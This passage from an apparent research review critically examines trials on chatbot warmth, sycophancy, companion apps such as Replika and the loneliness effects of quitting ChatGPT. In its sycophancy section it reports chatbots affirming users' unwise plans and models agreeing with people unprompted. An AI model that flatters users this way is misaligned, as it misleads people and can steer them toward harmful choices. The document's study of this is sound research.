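Scores for liking and attachment rose from the cold versions to the moderately warm one and then dipped. For both, b was positive while c and d were negative; c and d would be zero if each extra unit of warmth had the same effect. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5.

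Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ in the earlier study, so people did notice the extra warmth at λ = 1, but they didn't like it as much. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that too much displayed emotion or too many claims of lived experience put people off. This explanation is a guess, because the trial didn't vary those features separately. The exact position of the peak is also uncertain, because nobody tested values of λ between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

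The team scored 100 commercial chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. The median model from 2025 matched λ = 0.28, and scores rose by almost one point a year on the 10-point scale. A typical chatbot in 2025 was therefore a little less warm than the version people became most attached to.

Belief that AI is actually conscious rose linearly with the chatbot's warmth. The warmest chatbot increased this belief the most, even though people liked it less than the moderately warm one. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

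In the single-conversation trial, warmth had no significant effect on either this belief or the wish for future companionship. The researchers conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change them. However, people in that trial answered these questions a month after their only chat, while people who had repeated conversations answered in their final session. A single conversation might therefore have had an effect that faded before it was measured.

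### No measurable effect of warmth on psychosocial health

Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, social networks, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the month. The team combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the trial rules out all but small differences in these scores.

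The social score mixes loneliness with how many people someone can call on, so opposite changes in the two could cancel out.

The topic of conversation did have a small effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, while the policy debaters seemed to be 0.09 standard deviations better off. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 estimate. The interval isn't centered on the estimate, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

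Fréget and colleagues report that personal conversations in the French trial raised loneliness and lowered life satisfaction, a worse result than in the British trial. Osmonbekov reports that participants nonetheless rated the conversations as enjoyable. The two trials' results can both be right, because the French trial compared chatting with life as usual, while the British trial compared two conversation topics. Enjoying the conversations did not go with better emotional health in either trial.

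Zhao and colleagues also found no significant change in broad well-being when they took AI away from participants, and they cite the British result as consistent with theirs. But loneliness did fall. A comparison of warm and cold chatbots could easily miss that effect because both groups used a chatbot.

### Agreement without extra warmth

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with users, while every version used GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and style. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. A fourth group had no chatbot and only filled in surveys at the start and end. Language models tend to agree with people even when not instructed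 to, so the researchers had to run the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

The analysis covered 1,364 US adults. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreeing with the user could easily cause harm in these conversations, so the results may overstate the effects of flattering chatbots in conversations about more ordinary matters.

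Participants in all arms still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People in the sycophantic arm were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with others.

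The preference for advice was one of four primary outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral arms did not differ significantly on the other three, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. Social satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure, so that finding needs to be replicated.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an agreeable chatbot makes friends look worse by comparison. In the neutral arm, participants rated humans 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. In the sycophantic arm the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction with their social lives. The explanation is plausible, but both measures are ratings by the same person, so something unrelated to the chatbot may affect both. An argument with her sister, for example, may leave a participant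 feeling less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life.

Both trials found that a chatbot's manner can make people more inclined to turn to AI without any measurable gain in well-being. But the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week across all versions in the British trial, while in the American trial it rose slightly over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. This could be because the American participants always discussed a personal dilemma and answered right after each conversation, while half the British participants debated policy and all of them answered once a week. It could also be because the British measure included feeling connected to the chatbot, which may fade faster than feeling understood.

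How much a trial changes the chatbot's manner probably matters too. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of their engaging voice, which was a much milder intervention than either of these.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let a separate group of 500 people briefly try all three styles and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

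### From wanting a chatbot to depending on it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette that gives him hardly any pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split. They took ratings of the chatbot as a measure of liking and sadness at the end of the week as a measure of wanting, and sorted participants by whether each rose or fell over the month:

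| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will end up in this group, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rises to one in 11, or about 9 points, when people talk about emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of policy debates with a cold one.

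"Dependency" is a strong word for this group, because the classification uses only the direction of change. It would include someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while her sadness rose from 20 to 22. Average liking also fell with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones, so the warm arms would have had more people whose liking fell (the bottom row) even if wanting had changed equally in every arm. The final Friday's question about sadness probably pushed people in every arm toward the left-hand column. The test for warmth alone was one-sided, testing only for an increase, and its p-value of 0.025 would be 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. The combined result for warmth and emotional topics is stronger, at p = 0.002.

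The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, goes further and says that relationships with AI "lead to self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress". The paper's evidence for such a loop is that people who felt sadder when conversations ended were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. This correlation could simply reflect how much people enjoy talking to chatbots.

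The trial shows that warmth raises distress at losing the chatbot, which is part of emotional dependence. But on average, participants slightly disagreed that they were sad, and sadness alone doesn't establish dependence, since people also feel sad when a good television series ends. Calling participants dependent should require evidence that they struggle to stop or continue despite harm. This trial couldn't show either, because the researchers paid people to chat for a few minutes each weekday and then took the chatbot away.

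Another, more basic objection is that wanting a useful product isn't a harm. Commuters would be upset to lose their train line, but that wouldn't mean they need treatment. The objection applies well to the trial's measure of reliance, which counts acting on the chatbot's advice as a sign of attachment.

Continuing to use a chatbot is weak evidence of a problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion chatbot or played word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) identifies the chatbot as Replika. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

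The objection is less convincing for the extra attachment that warmth produced, because people didn't find the warm versions any more helpful. They got some enjoyment and a slightly better mood after each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, though the mood benefit shrank over the month. Enjoyment has value even when it doesn't improve well-being, but these results mean that a company can make users more attached to a chatbot without making it more useful to them.

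Whether that harms anyone depends on what they give up for it. Both trials set the number of conversations, so participants had little chance to let chatting displace other activities. A better trial would randomize warmth, let people chat for as long as they liked, and measure whether those with the warm version kept going even as they lost sleep or time with friends. So far, the closest evidence of such a loss in either trial is the 0.19-point drop in satisfaction with other people that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

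## Trials that compare a chatbot with a person, a diary or a game

Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones can't show whether talking to a chatbot helps a lonely person more than texting a classmate, doing a crossword or doing nothing. Four trials compared a chatbot with other ways of spending the time, and their results seem to conflict. In one, adults felt less lonely just after each conversation. In two others, people who had chatted for two or three weeks were no less lonely than people who had kept a diary or played word games. The fourth found a small benefit over six weeks, but its comparison group was given no activity.

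### Fifteen minutes a day for a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) began with single sessions. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Loneliness fell by about 7 points in people who talked to a chatbot or to another person, and rose by 5 points in people who did nothing. In a later session, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a businesslike assistant running on the same model reduced it by 2.1.

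The team ran a seven-day trial in April 2024 to test whether repeated use would still bring this relief. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to be caring and friendly. After every ten messages from a user, the software updated a short summary of information about that person so that later conversations could refer to earlier ones. If the user sent nothing for two minutes, the chatbot sent a message to check in.

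People in the chatbot arm rated their loneliness, chatted for 15 minutes and rated it again. People in the control arm just rated their loneliness once a day, which took about a minute and a half. The analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot arm and the 362 in the control arm who completed all seven days.

Loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. It fell on all seven days, most on the first and by about the same amount on each of the other six, so people kept benefiting after the novelty had worn off, at least within a week. After their conversations, people in the chatbot arm were significantly less lonely than those in the control arm on four of the seven days, and the difference was close to significant on two more.

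The control group did not give a second rating 15 minutes after the first, so this trial can't show how much of the daily fall in loneliness would have happened after any short break. The single sessions provide some evidence on this, because doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier, and a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion left their loneliness about the same.

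### The relief did not build up

Loneliness also fell in the control arm, by 1.42 points a day, although its members only answered the questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People may also give milder answers as a questionnaire becomes familiar.

If the relief had built up over the week, people in the chatbot arm would have arrived at each session less and less lonely compared with the control arm. The team's statistical model makes it possible to check this. In simplified form, it is:

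loneliness = α + β₁ × before + β₂ × day + β₃ × (before × day) + the person's usual level + error

Here "before" is 1 for a rating made before a conversation and 0 for one made after it. The estimates were 7.61 for β₁, −0.92 for β₂ and −0.43 for β₃. Loneliness before the conversations therefore fell by 0.92 + 0.43 = 1.35 points a day, almost the same as in the control arm. (This reading of the coefficients fits the averages. On day 4, the middle of the week, the model gives a gap of 7.61 − 4 × 0.43 = 5.89 points between the two ratings, and the observed average gap was 5.90.)

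So people who chatted every day came back the next day about as lonely as they would probably have been without the chatbot. Their average score before a conversation, 36.6, was also no lower than the control arm's midweek scores of 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. In his 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas similarly describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

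Without a control arm, this trial would have overstated the chatbot's effect. In the model, loneliness in the chatbot arm fell by almost 13 points between the week's first and last ratings, but the control arm's rate of decline accounts for about 8.5 of those points.

The team also asked whether people underestimate how much a chatbot helps. A separate group of 246 people imagined a week of conversations and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each one. They predicted an average fall of 4.4 points, compared with the actual 5.9. But this difference wasn't significant on any single day, or in the model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person (p = 0.17). It was significant only when the team pooled the ratings from all seven days and tested them as if each came from a different person. A similar mistake probably exaggerated the arm effects in the March version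 of the MIT Media Lab trial.

The single-session study gives better evidence that people underestimate how much less lonely they will feel after chatting. Its participants expected to score about 44 on a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection after chatting, but scored 34. However, people who watched YouTube videos also felt less lonely afterward than they had expected, so the error isn't specific to chatbots.

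### Replika compared with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword on the New York Times site. Both activities involve typing alone at a screen, on a site that rewards regular visits and advertises a subscription, so a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to having a daily routine or a new app.

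The researchers checked compliance unusually closely. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and Guingrich verified them herself. Participants also earned a bonus for doing the task on at least five days a week. Both arms averaged 6.6 days a week, so low use can't explain why the chatbot arm didn't benefit.

The arms did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, an 18-item measure that includes satisfaction with friendships, a sense of belonging and having support in a crisis. They also did not differ in how helpful or harmful people thought the activity had been for their relationships. But only 155 people finished, about 78 in each arm, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. A large change in either direction is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed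 one of 0.20, the size of the drop after each session in the seven-day trial.

The groups did differ for a while on one outcome, desire to connect. On day 7, people in the Replika arm scored 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar on day 14 and had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger wish to connect with other people. If they are right, it counts against the worry that chatbots satisfy people's need for company and leave them less interested in their friends. But the questions covered only whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", without specifying from whom, so people who wanted to talk to Replika could also have scored high.

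### What a mediation analysis can show

Guingrich and Graziano argue that the lack of an overall effect hides a process that varies from person to person. People with a stronger desire to connect on day 1 later saw Replika as more human, for example by agreeing that it was conscious or could feel love. People who saw it as more human reported larger effects of chatting on their social lives. The researchers conclude that seeing the chatbot as human links the desire to connect to the social impact.

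A mediation analysis tests a chain of this kind with two regressions:

humanizing = a₀ + a × desire + error

impact = b₀ + b × humanizing + c × desire + error

The product a × b estimates how much of the relation between desire and impact is mediated by humanizing. With a estimated at 0.54 and b at 0.30, the indirect effect was 0.16. According to the researchers, this effect accounted for about 57% of the total relation.

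In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign the first variable in the chain, so its effect on the mediator (a) is causal. They don't assign the mediator, so its link to the outcome (b) is only a correlation, and something else may affect both. In the Replika analysis, the first variable wasn't assigned either. Researchers assigned people to Replika or word games, but the analysis compares people within the Replika group who arrived with different desires. Every link in the chain is therefore a correlation, as open to other explanations as a survey result would be.

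Some people may tend to give high ratings whatever the question. They would rate Replika highly for having feelings and also say that it helped their friendships a lot. That would produce a positive b even if seeing the chatbot as human had no effect.

The word-game arm suggests that something like this happened. Some players attributed mental states to the games, perhaps as they might to an opponent, and those who did so more also reported more social impact from playing. The estimate for b was 0.31, almost the same as in the Replika arm. Regarding Wordle as conscious is unlikely to have improved players' family relationships. More likely, some participants tended to give high ratings on both measures, which could also explain much of the relation in the Replika arm.

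Another difficulty is that the surveys measured humanizing and social impact at the same time, so either could have come first. For example, if rehearsing a difficult conversation with Replika helped someone have it with her sister, she might then begin to think of Replika as more human.

The analysis still has some value because it could have contradicted the proposed chain. People who wanted connection saw Replika as more human than others did, as the theory predicts, but people who were lonelier on day 1 were no more likely to humanize it. This gives some reason to look at people who actively want company, who are not necessarily the loneliest.

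The Replika study gives much less reason to think that humanizing a chatbot changes a person's social life. Its "impact" measure was how much impact people believed chatting had, whether harmful or helpful. On the separate social health scale, people who humanized Replika scored about the same as those who didn't. A stronger test would randomly assign features that make a chatbot seem more or less human. Kirk and colleagues came close to this by varying warmth. Their warmer chatbots strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious but had no measurable effect on social health.

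### Sam, a classmate or one sentence a day

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared the chatbot Sam with a fellow first-year student and with a one-sentence diary. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The 296 students did their assigned activity on the messaging app Discord every day for two weeks. Students in both chat groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

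The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. According to the news site 404 Media, loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other two arms. Students who wrote a single sentence a day had the same small fall as those who talked to Sam, so the 2% may have come from settling in at university or from repeating the questionnaire.

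Students who texted a peer also felt less isolated and had more positive moods. The chatbot, Sam, eased only negative moods. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li called it a "digital painkiller".

The researchers used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy. A lack of warmth therefore doesn't seem to explain why Sam had no effect on loneliness. But students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward their peers. The researchers suggest that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot has no problems of its own for a student to help with.

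This explanation is reasonable, but the trial doesn't isolate it. A classmate can also invite someone to a study group, and about a third of the students in the peer arm exchanged contact details. The prospect of an actual friend may account for some of the benefit. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people text a human partner they know they will never meet, or talk to a chatbot that asks for support.

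In his review, De Freitas objects that the peers had met briefly in person beforehand. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also reports this meeting, which took place in the laboratory. Meeting may have given the pairs some trust before they began texting. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for texting a complete stranger than the headlines implied, and an entirely online version might find a smaller benefit.

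The objection applies only to the peer arm, though. Students who talked to Sam and students who kept the diary had no partner to meet, so an introduction can't explain why Sam did no better than a diary of one sentence a day. De Freitas also questions whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did and could return to a topic a student had raised days before. De Freitas has some stake in this dispute, since he led the seven-day trial with the more favorable result.

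The trial's size is a bigger limitation. With about 99 students per arm, it could have missed a modest benefit from Sam. The results in the peer arm also weren't independent, because students were paired. If a pair became friends, both students' loneliness scores probably fell. The arm had only around 50 pairs, so the 9% figure is less precise than it would be with 99 independent results.

After the two weeks, Li's team left the chat rooms open for another week. Only 3% of the diary arm carried on, compared with 14% of the students with the chatbot Sam and 33% of those with a peer. In the Princeton trial, 22% of the Replika arm kept chatting after the end, while 62% of the game arm kept playing word games such as Wordle. How habit-forming a chatbot seems therefore depends a good deal on what it is compared with.

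### A wellness app compared with a waiting list

The fourth trial looks more favorable to chatbots. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the Flourish app with 486 undergraduates at three US colleges in fall 2024. De Freitas's review cites the trial as evidence that a "wellness-oriented AI companion" improved students' well-being over six weeks, compared with students who didn't get the app.

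The Flourish app has a chatbot named Sunnie, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Users record their mood, talk to Sunnie about it and then get a suggestion, such as going for a walk, writing down three good things or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students in the app arm to use it at least two days a week. Students on the waiting list carried on as usual.

Loneliness fell in both arms, which might happen in any autumn term as students make friends. In the app arm it fell by an extra 0.05 points every two weeks on the three-question loneliness scale, or 0.15 points over the six weeks. The standardized coefficient was −0.03, which is very small. Students with the app also reported a greater sense of belonging and more resilience. At the end, their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control arm's. Negative mood, depression, anxiety and stress did not differ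 significantly between the arms.

The mood results are the reverse of those in the trial with Sam, where the chatbot reduced negative moods but did not change positive ones. Neither trial replicates the other's finding, though both could support a headline that chatbots improve students' mood.

Six of the eight main outcomes significantly favored the app, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would have lowered the threshold to about 0.006, and none of the six would have met it. That correction is too strict for outcomes that overlap as much as belonging and loneliness do. Still, none of these results is strong individually, and the loneliness result (p = 0.04) is among the weaker ones.

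A larger problem is that the control group was a waiting list. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control, some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported or from students' guesses about the study's purpose. Students in the app arm knew they had received a science-based well-being app, while those on the waiting list received nothing comparable.

Even if the app caused the benefit, the conversations with Sunnie may not have been responsible. Students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. In the seven-day trial, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day and were no less lonely when they came back. The researchers suspect that the app reduced loneliness partly by getting students to do things with other people. In that case, the trial is evidence that activities such as giving compliments and taking walks help, and a printed list of suggestions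 might have had some of the same effect.

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, the company behind the app, and sit on its board. De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. Researchers without such ties handled recruitment and data collection, and the team made its data and code public.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | What the control arm did | When people rated their loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
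|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Answered a questionnaire | Minutes after each chat | Less lonely than the control arm on most days |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Played word games | Weekly for three weeks | No significant difference |
| Trial with Sam (UBC News) | Wrote one sentence a day | The day after the two weeks ended | No better than the diary |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waited for the app | Every two weeks for six weeks | Slightly faster fall than the control arm |

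The two favorable results come from the trials whose control arms had no activity. When the control arm had even a small daily task, the chatbot had no advantage. Four trials are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect these results if part of the benefit comes from a pleasant routine and attention from researchers.

The comparison arm can't be the whole explanation, because the French trial by Fréget and colleagues also compared chatting with life as usual, and its chatbot users ended up lonelier. What people did with the chatbot probably also matters. Daily conversations about their personal lives may have led some of the French participants to brood, while Flourish repeatedly prompted its users to go and do something else.

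Most of the difference between the results of the seven-day trial and the trial with Sam comes from when participants were questioned. De Freitas's participants answered within minutes of chatting, while Li's answered the day after the trial ended. Li told 404 Media that she expects people to feel better right after a conversation, and De Freitas accepts that the relief didn't build up. They disagree mainly about how much a benefit matters if it is gone by the next day.

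Relief from loneliness may be worth having even if it is temporary, and Li herself says that a chatbot could help someone who feels desperately lonely at three in the morning. The danger is that relief makes people less inclined to look for lasting company. None of the four trials recorded how much time people spent with others, so they offer little evidence on that point beyond the brief and ambiguous rise in the desire to connect among Replika users.

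The wording of the questions may add to the effect of timing. Participants in the seven-day trial reported whether they felt left out at that moment, which can change in a quarter of an hour. Guingrich and Graziano used a 20-item scale that measures how often people feel that way. One good chat barely changes how often someone feels left out, so this scale will tend to miss short-lived relief.

Differences between the chatbots are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4 is a larger model than the one behind Sam, and participants in the seven-day trial probably talked for longer than students who exchanged a few messages. But Sam showed more empathy than the human partners who did reduce loneliness. A more capable model might hold a better conversation, but it still couldn't join someone at a social event.

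The participants also differed in ways that limit all four trials. The seven-day trial recruited adults online, with an average age of about 40. Two of the others recruited students, who have hundreds of potential friends nearby. Petrova reports that the average student in the trial with Sam rarely felt very isolated at the start, which left less loneliness for a chatbot to relieve, although the peers did relieve some. Dunn told UBC News that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults.

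None of the four trials set out to recruit isolated people. A housebound 80-year-old can't easily be paired with a classmate and might otherwise watch television. The closest comparison to television in these studies is the YouTube arm of De Freitas's single-session experiment, in which 37 people watched videos for 15 minutes. Their loneliness fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 7 points for people who talked to the chatbot.

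## A trial that took AI assistants away for two weeks

The trials described so far asked people to talk to a chatbot, often about personal matters, but many people use ChatGPT for routine tasks such as rewriting an email. Zhao and colleagues, at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, studied this ordinary use by paying regular users to stop. In November 2026 they reported that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person than those who gave them up for one day.

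### Why take a product away

In a deactivation trial, researchers recruit people who already use a product and randomly assign some of them to stop. If those who stop end up less lonely than those who continue, using the product was keeping them lonelier. A trial that gives a chatbot to new users can miss this effect, because someone may use ChatGPT for months before she starts asking it about the boiler instead of calling her father.

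This design is modeled on research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook less after the trial ended.

Such breaks tend to have small effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with 19,857 Facebook users, in which staying off Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations.

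The control group in that trial also left Facebook, but only for the first week. Everyone had joined a study about quitting and had quit, so the groups differed only in how long people stayed away and how much they earned. This makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expect of their group. Zhao's team borrowed this design, so their trial measures the effect of thirteen extra days without AI.

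### How the team kept people off AI

Between May and July 2026, the team enrolled 625 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last condition excluded people who would have wanted more money, and they may be the ones who rely on AI most.

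Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that 84.7% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, reports that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of participants' past chats. But about four-fifths had used AI for something social at least once, so most people in the trial may have given up a little company along with the practical help.

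Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. Because they could still open ChatGPT on their phones, the extension also checked their account's list of recent conversations, which covers all devices. Sending a single message during the break counted as a violation, as did admitting to using any assistant.

This did not cover other companies' phone apps. If a participant used Gemini on her phone, the team would find out only if she told them, and she might not tell them for fear of losing her bonus. Undetected use would probably shrink the measured effect.

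| | Two-week arm | One-day arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Bonus for abstaining | $80 | $5.71 |
| Completed the survey at the end of the two weeks | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Abstained fully, among those who completed it | 214 (81.4%) | 217 (91.6%) |

The main comparison includes people who broke the rules. If those who did so in the two-week arm gained nothing from the break, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.10. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because someone who sent one message on day nine still had almost the whole break.

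20% of participants dropped out before the two weeks ended. More people left the one-day arm, which had the easier task, perhaps because $5.71 gave them little reason to keep filling in surveys. If the people who left were the ones whose loneliness was falling, their absence would make that arm look lonelier than it was, and the break would seem to help more than it did.

The difference in drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole result. The one-day arm lost about 37 more people than it would have at the other arm's drop-out rate. Their absence alone could produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed (0.10 ÷ (37 ÷ 274)). Few people change that much in two weeks. The team also got similar estimates when it gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out.

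### Less lonely, but not noticeably happier

The differences below are in baseline standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues report a difference in loneliness of −0.10, averaged over the surveys during the break. Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference was −0.16, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 44th.

| Outcome, two-week arm minus one-day arm | During the break | Two weeks after it |
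|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.03) | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice | Not significant | +0.18 (p = 0.025) |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 (p = 0.29) |
| Other measures of well-being | Not significant | +0.07 (p = 0.32) |

People in the two-week arm also reported interacting with more people in person. The evidence that they spent more time socializing is weaker than the abstract suggests. Their average socializing time over the two weeks was not significantly higher than the other arm's (p = 0.077), although their socializing time grew significantly faster. Faster growth would make sense if people needed a few days to find someone else to ask, but it is less convincing than a clear difference in the average.

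The results in the table leave open whether giving up AI improves people's mood. The estimate for emotional state, 0.08, is slightly larger than the 0.060 in the big Facebook trial, which had about thirty times as many participants. The p-value implies that effects from about −0.07 to +0.22 would fit the data, so the benefit could easily be as large as the one from leaving Facebook, or there could be none.

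The extra contact with people doesn't seem to have reduced the time spent working. The two arms worked about the same number of hours (p = 0.576), according to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*. But the team didn't measure how much people got done, so they may have done less in those hours.

### Asking a person instead

AI assistants might give a person more time with friends, for example by saving her an hour on a report. They might also give her less reason to talk to colleagues, by answering questions she would otherwise have asked them. In this trial, the second effect seems to have been stronger.

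Zhao and colleagues call this displacement. Researchers have long suspected that time online replaces time with other people, but the argument here doesn't depend on time. Asking a brother-in-law which drill to buy takes five minutes. People rarely ask such questions for company, but they may get some anyway, and perhaps an invitation to borrow his drill. A chatbot can give equally good advice without either, and the person asking doesn't have to worry about being a nuisance.

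The direct evidence is participants' short written answers about how their social lives had changed. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI. Others said they were less distracted and paid more attention in conversations, which is a different mechanism. About 42% of the answers described little or no change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*.

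These answers show that some people did turn to others for help, and researchers can use them to decide what to measure next. But they can't show how much of the fall in loneliness came from those requests. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and being asked about their social lives may lead them to look for a change to report. The 42% figure isn't strong evidence against displacement either, since an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations could come from a minority of participants or from changes too small to notice.

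In an exploratory mediation analysis, the team found signs that more socializing and greater satisfaction with it may explain part of the fall in loneliness. Unlike the Replika analysis, this one starts from a condition the researchers assigned, but the link between socializing and loneliness is still only a correlation. People who felt less lonely for some other reason may have socialized more.

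In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on requests for help. They showed 248 knowledge workers ten short scenarios about work tasks, some with AI and some without, and asked how willing they would be to seek a particular colleague's help. Willingness was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the scenario involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and smallest for looking up information (0.12 points, not statistically significant).

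Participants said they preferred not to bother colleagues with factual questions even without AI, so AI had few such requests to displace. This fits the written answers about brainstorming better than those about recipes, though asking one's mother for a soup recipe may feel like less of an imposition than asking a colleague for a sales figure. The study measured intentions in imagined situations, and participants always saw the scenario without AI before the one with it, which may have made the comparison rather obvious.

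People who lose their assistant don't always turn to someone else. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. They analyzed ten diaries and had no control group, so they couldn't estimate an effect. Several participants found it socially difficult to ask people for help, and one feared looking like someone who pesters others with questions he could have searched for. Some put tasks off until the study ended or gave up on them. But the break led some to ask for help, and two found that people helped them more than the models had.

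If displacement is real, there are ways to respond other than banning assistants. In the scenarios with AI, Chow and colleagues found that people were 0.31 points more willing to seek help if they had used the AI in a workspace that colleagues could see. Colleagues who can see the problem need less explanation, and can see that the person asking has tried to solve it. Zhao and colleagues favor assistants that help people work together over abstinence, given how useful AI is at work.

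### How much weight the result can bear

A p-value of 0.03 is modest evidence. It implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost twice the estimate or close to zero. Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, along with emotional state, well-being and psychological needs such as autonomy. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither loneliness result would meet it.

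Dolan and iProfesional both point out that the team had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what it found. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the main model used several surveys from each person, which helps make the estimate more precise, and the p-value already reflects the precision the trial achieved. But if the true effect is 0.10, a trial this precise would get a significant result only slightly more than half the time. Significant estimates from such trials tend to be too large, because low estimates don't reach significance.

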